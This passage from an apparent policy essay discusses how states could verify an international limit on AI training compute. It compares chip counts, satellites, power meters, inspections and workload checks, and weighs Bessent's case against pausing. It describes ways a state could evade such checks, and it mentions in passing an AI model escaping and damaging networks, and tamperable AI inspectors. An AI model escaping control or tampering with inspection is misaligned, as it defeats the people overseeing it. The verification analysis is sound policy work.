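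10²⁶ / (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 96 days

At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run needs 60 megawatts. State A has to notice the run within about three months, or it will learn of the breach only once the model exists.

An agreement can require each state to declare its data centres, chips and large training runs. A declaration can't by itself expose a state that lies carefully, but inspectors can compare it with other evidence. It also makes cheating easier to prove, because another state only has to find one undeclared site and doesn't have to work out what the site was used for.

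Suppose State B has 530,000 AI chips but declares only 500,000. State A uses sales records, customs data and factory output to estimate the total at 530,000, with a possible error of 6% in either direction. The true number could then be anywhere from about 498,000 to 562,000. B's declaration falls within that range, so A can't tell that it is false. If B had 5.3 million chips, A's estimate would have to be ten times as accurate to give A the same chance of noticing 30,000 undeclared chips.

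Counting a country's chips is harder when its companies use chips abroad. IFP notes that the White House believes Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand. An agreement between only the United States and China would not cover such a training run unless the host country joined or each state was also responsible for what its companies did abroad.

**Power monitoring.** A new 60-megawatt building in the countryside needs a large electricity connection and gives off a lot of heat, so satellites have a decent chance of finding it. Satellites are of little help if B hides the run inside a declared one-gigawatt site, where it would use only 6% of the power.

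Power meters inside the site could reveal more. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, so their power use rises and falls together, while the power use of chips serving customers varies with demand. State B could disguise the pattern with useless calculations. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise, because a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers.

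**Inspections.** Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and see how the machines are connected. If B has wired 30,000 chips together tightly at a site that supposedly only answers customers' questions, they should ask why. But they can't tell what a chip calculated last month by looking at it. They also can't inspect a site they don't know about, which is why interviews and protection for whistleblowers matter. A secret run of this size would probably involve dozens of people, any of whom might reveal it.

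**Checks on workloads.** The data centre keeps a sealed record of its work. A trusted machine then picks random pieces, runs them again and compares the results, without showing State A the model or its data. If B has disguised its training run as something else and the run makes up 6% of the recorded work, 50 checks would hit part of it with a probability of:

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

This takes little computing, since an inspector repeats only a tiny share of the work. But it misses anything B runs on undeclared chips, because that work never enters the record. Workload checks are therefore of little use without good chip counts.

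The checks also have to trace where each model came from. State B could train for just under 10²⁵ operations, call the result finished, and use it as the starting point for a "new" model. After ten such runs, it would have the model it wanted, and every run would look legal. To prevent this, the agreement's limit would have to apply to the total compute used over a model's whole history.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Could states use it today? |
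| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | Contradictions with other evidence | A consistent lie | Yes |
| Chip counts | Large gaps between supply and declared stock | Small gaps, smuggled chips and rented chips abroad | Partly |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large undeclared sites | Runs inside declared sites | Yes, with gaps |
| Power meters in data centres | Some patterns typical of training | Disguised runs and much reinforcement learning | Not reliably |
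| Inspections | Undeclared chips and suspicious wiring at known sites | Past calculations and unknown sites | Yes, if both states allow them |
| Workload checks | False descriptions of recorded work | Work on undeclared chips | No |

IFP lists four technologies that could check how a data centre uses its chips: power meters, security features in the chips, spot checks on computation, and AI inspectors. An AI inspector would be a model that examined secret data, reported only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then erased its record of the data. Each state would have to trust the model and believe that the other hadn't tampered with it, which seems difficult while developers still struggle to control their own models.

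None of the four is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. Most of the promising ideas don't yet have a working prototype. MIRI's draft is consistent with this, since it would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to chips because reliable checks probably require it.

Today, states could verify a crude limit more easily than a precise one. If they agreed to switch off certain data centres, inspectors would only have to confirm that the machines were off. It is much harder to confirm that a busy data centre is doing medical research and not training a banned model. IFP therefore warns that without better tools, "pacing" could in practice mean pausing.

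The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them from outside. It allowed underground tests because instruments couldn't reliably distinguish the smaller ones from earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections to permit. An AI agreement might likewise start with what countries can check, limiting very large training runs at known sites and leaving smaller experiments alone, though it would miss dangerous models that need little compute.

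The better tools needed to keep an international limit possible don't look very expensive. IFP proposes that a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists build test clusters. A single modern rack costs over $3 million and an ideal set-up might cost tens of millions, compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on evaluation over five years. In one proposed contest, teams would sign mock agreements about their own clusters and win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. This would be a much better test than a demonstration by the inventors, because a state that breaks an agreement will also try to fool the equipment.

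### Whether competition with China rules out a limit

On 8 September, Bessent gave the main argument against slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk from AI.

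The case against the United States pausing alone does not depend on China being reckless or AI being safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But IFP puts the American lead at about eight months, so if the United States stopped for a year and China kept its present pace, China would end up about four months ahead. The dangerous models would still arrive, but a Chinese company would build them and American officials would have less influence over how. A lead in AI might also bring a military or cyber advantage that the other side could never make up.

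China's public position gives Bessent some support. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused American companies of "fearmongering", and White reports that China had no plans to slow its own development. Bessent has also argued that Beijing is willing to discuss AI only because the United States is ahead. If he is right, giving up the lead would remove China's reason to negotiate.

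Bessent's argument is a strong case against a long American pause that China doesn't join. It is much weaker against an agreement that both sides have to keep, because the United States could resume as soon as it caught China cheating. If China had carried on at its usual pace, the American lead would shrink from eight months to five if detection took three months, and China would be a month ahead if it took nine. The risk depends on how quickly each side can detect a breach compared with the size of the lead, so better verification would answer part of Bessent's argument. Faster progress would make the problem worse, because three months of cheating could then produce a much more capable model.

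An agreement also has to appeal to China, but a freeze would keep China in second place. According to IFP, American developers have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese developers, so the United States could train a banned model by hiding a much smaller share of its chips than China would have to hide. China would therefore need more accurate verification than the United States would.

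IFP and Amodei both propose combining talks with tight export controls, but the two are in tension. A bigger lead would give the United States more time to detect cheating, and perhaps more leverage. IFP thinks better controls, along with measures against distillation, could extend the lead to over two years in the best case. But China has little reason to accept a limit if the controls will stay in place whatever it does. Aguirre's approach at least offers something in return, because members get access to hardware that outsiders don't. Even that might not be enough, since Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own.

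Both countries also share some of the danger. If a Chinese model escapes and damages American networks, an eight-month American lead won't help much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions what a lead would achieve. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States will still control it. Bessent's argument is incomplete without an answer to this last point, because a country gains little from winning the race if it can't control what it has built.

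Chinese officials have repeatedly expressed interest in cooperation. In May, Guo told reporters that the two countries should work together on AI's development and governance. In September, Beijing described the dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). Xi's remarks in Shenzhen and the *Qiushi* essay on loss of control suggest that the worry reaches fairly high in the Party. None of this is an offer to limit training, and Beijing gives up nothing by supporting "governance" while its companies continue to train models.

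The United States hasn't publicly offered a limit either, and Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails. Bessent is more open to cooperation than his best-known remark suggests. In early October he criticised AI "alarmism" but accepted that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). "The Chinese won't pause" may well be true, but neither government is publicly known to have asked the other what it would accept.

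IFP suggests a way to find out without either side giving up its position. The two governments could use their dialogue to draft guidelines for automated AI research and discuss which verification methods they would trust. They could then try those methods on one data centre in each country, with no secret models in either and no limit in force. If Beijing refused even that, Bessent's claim would look much stronger. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
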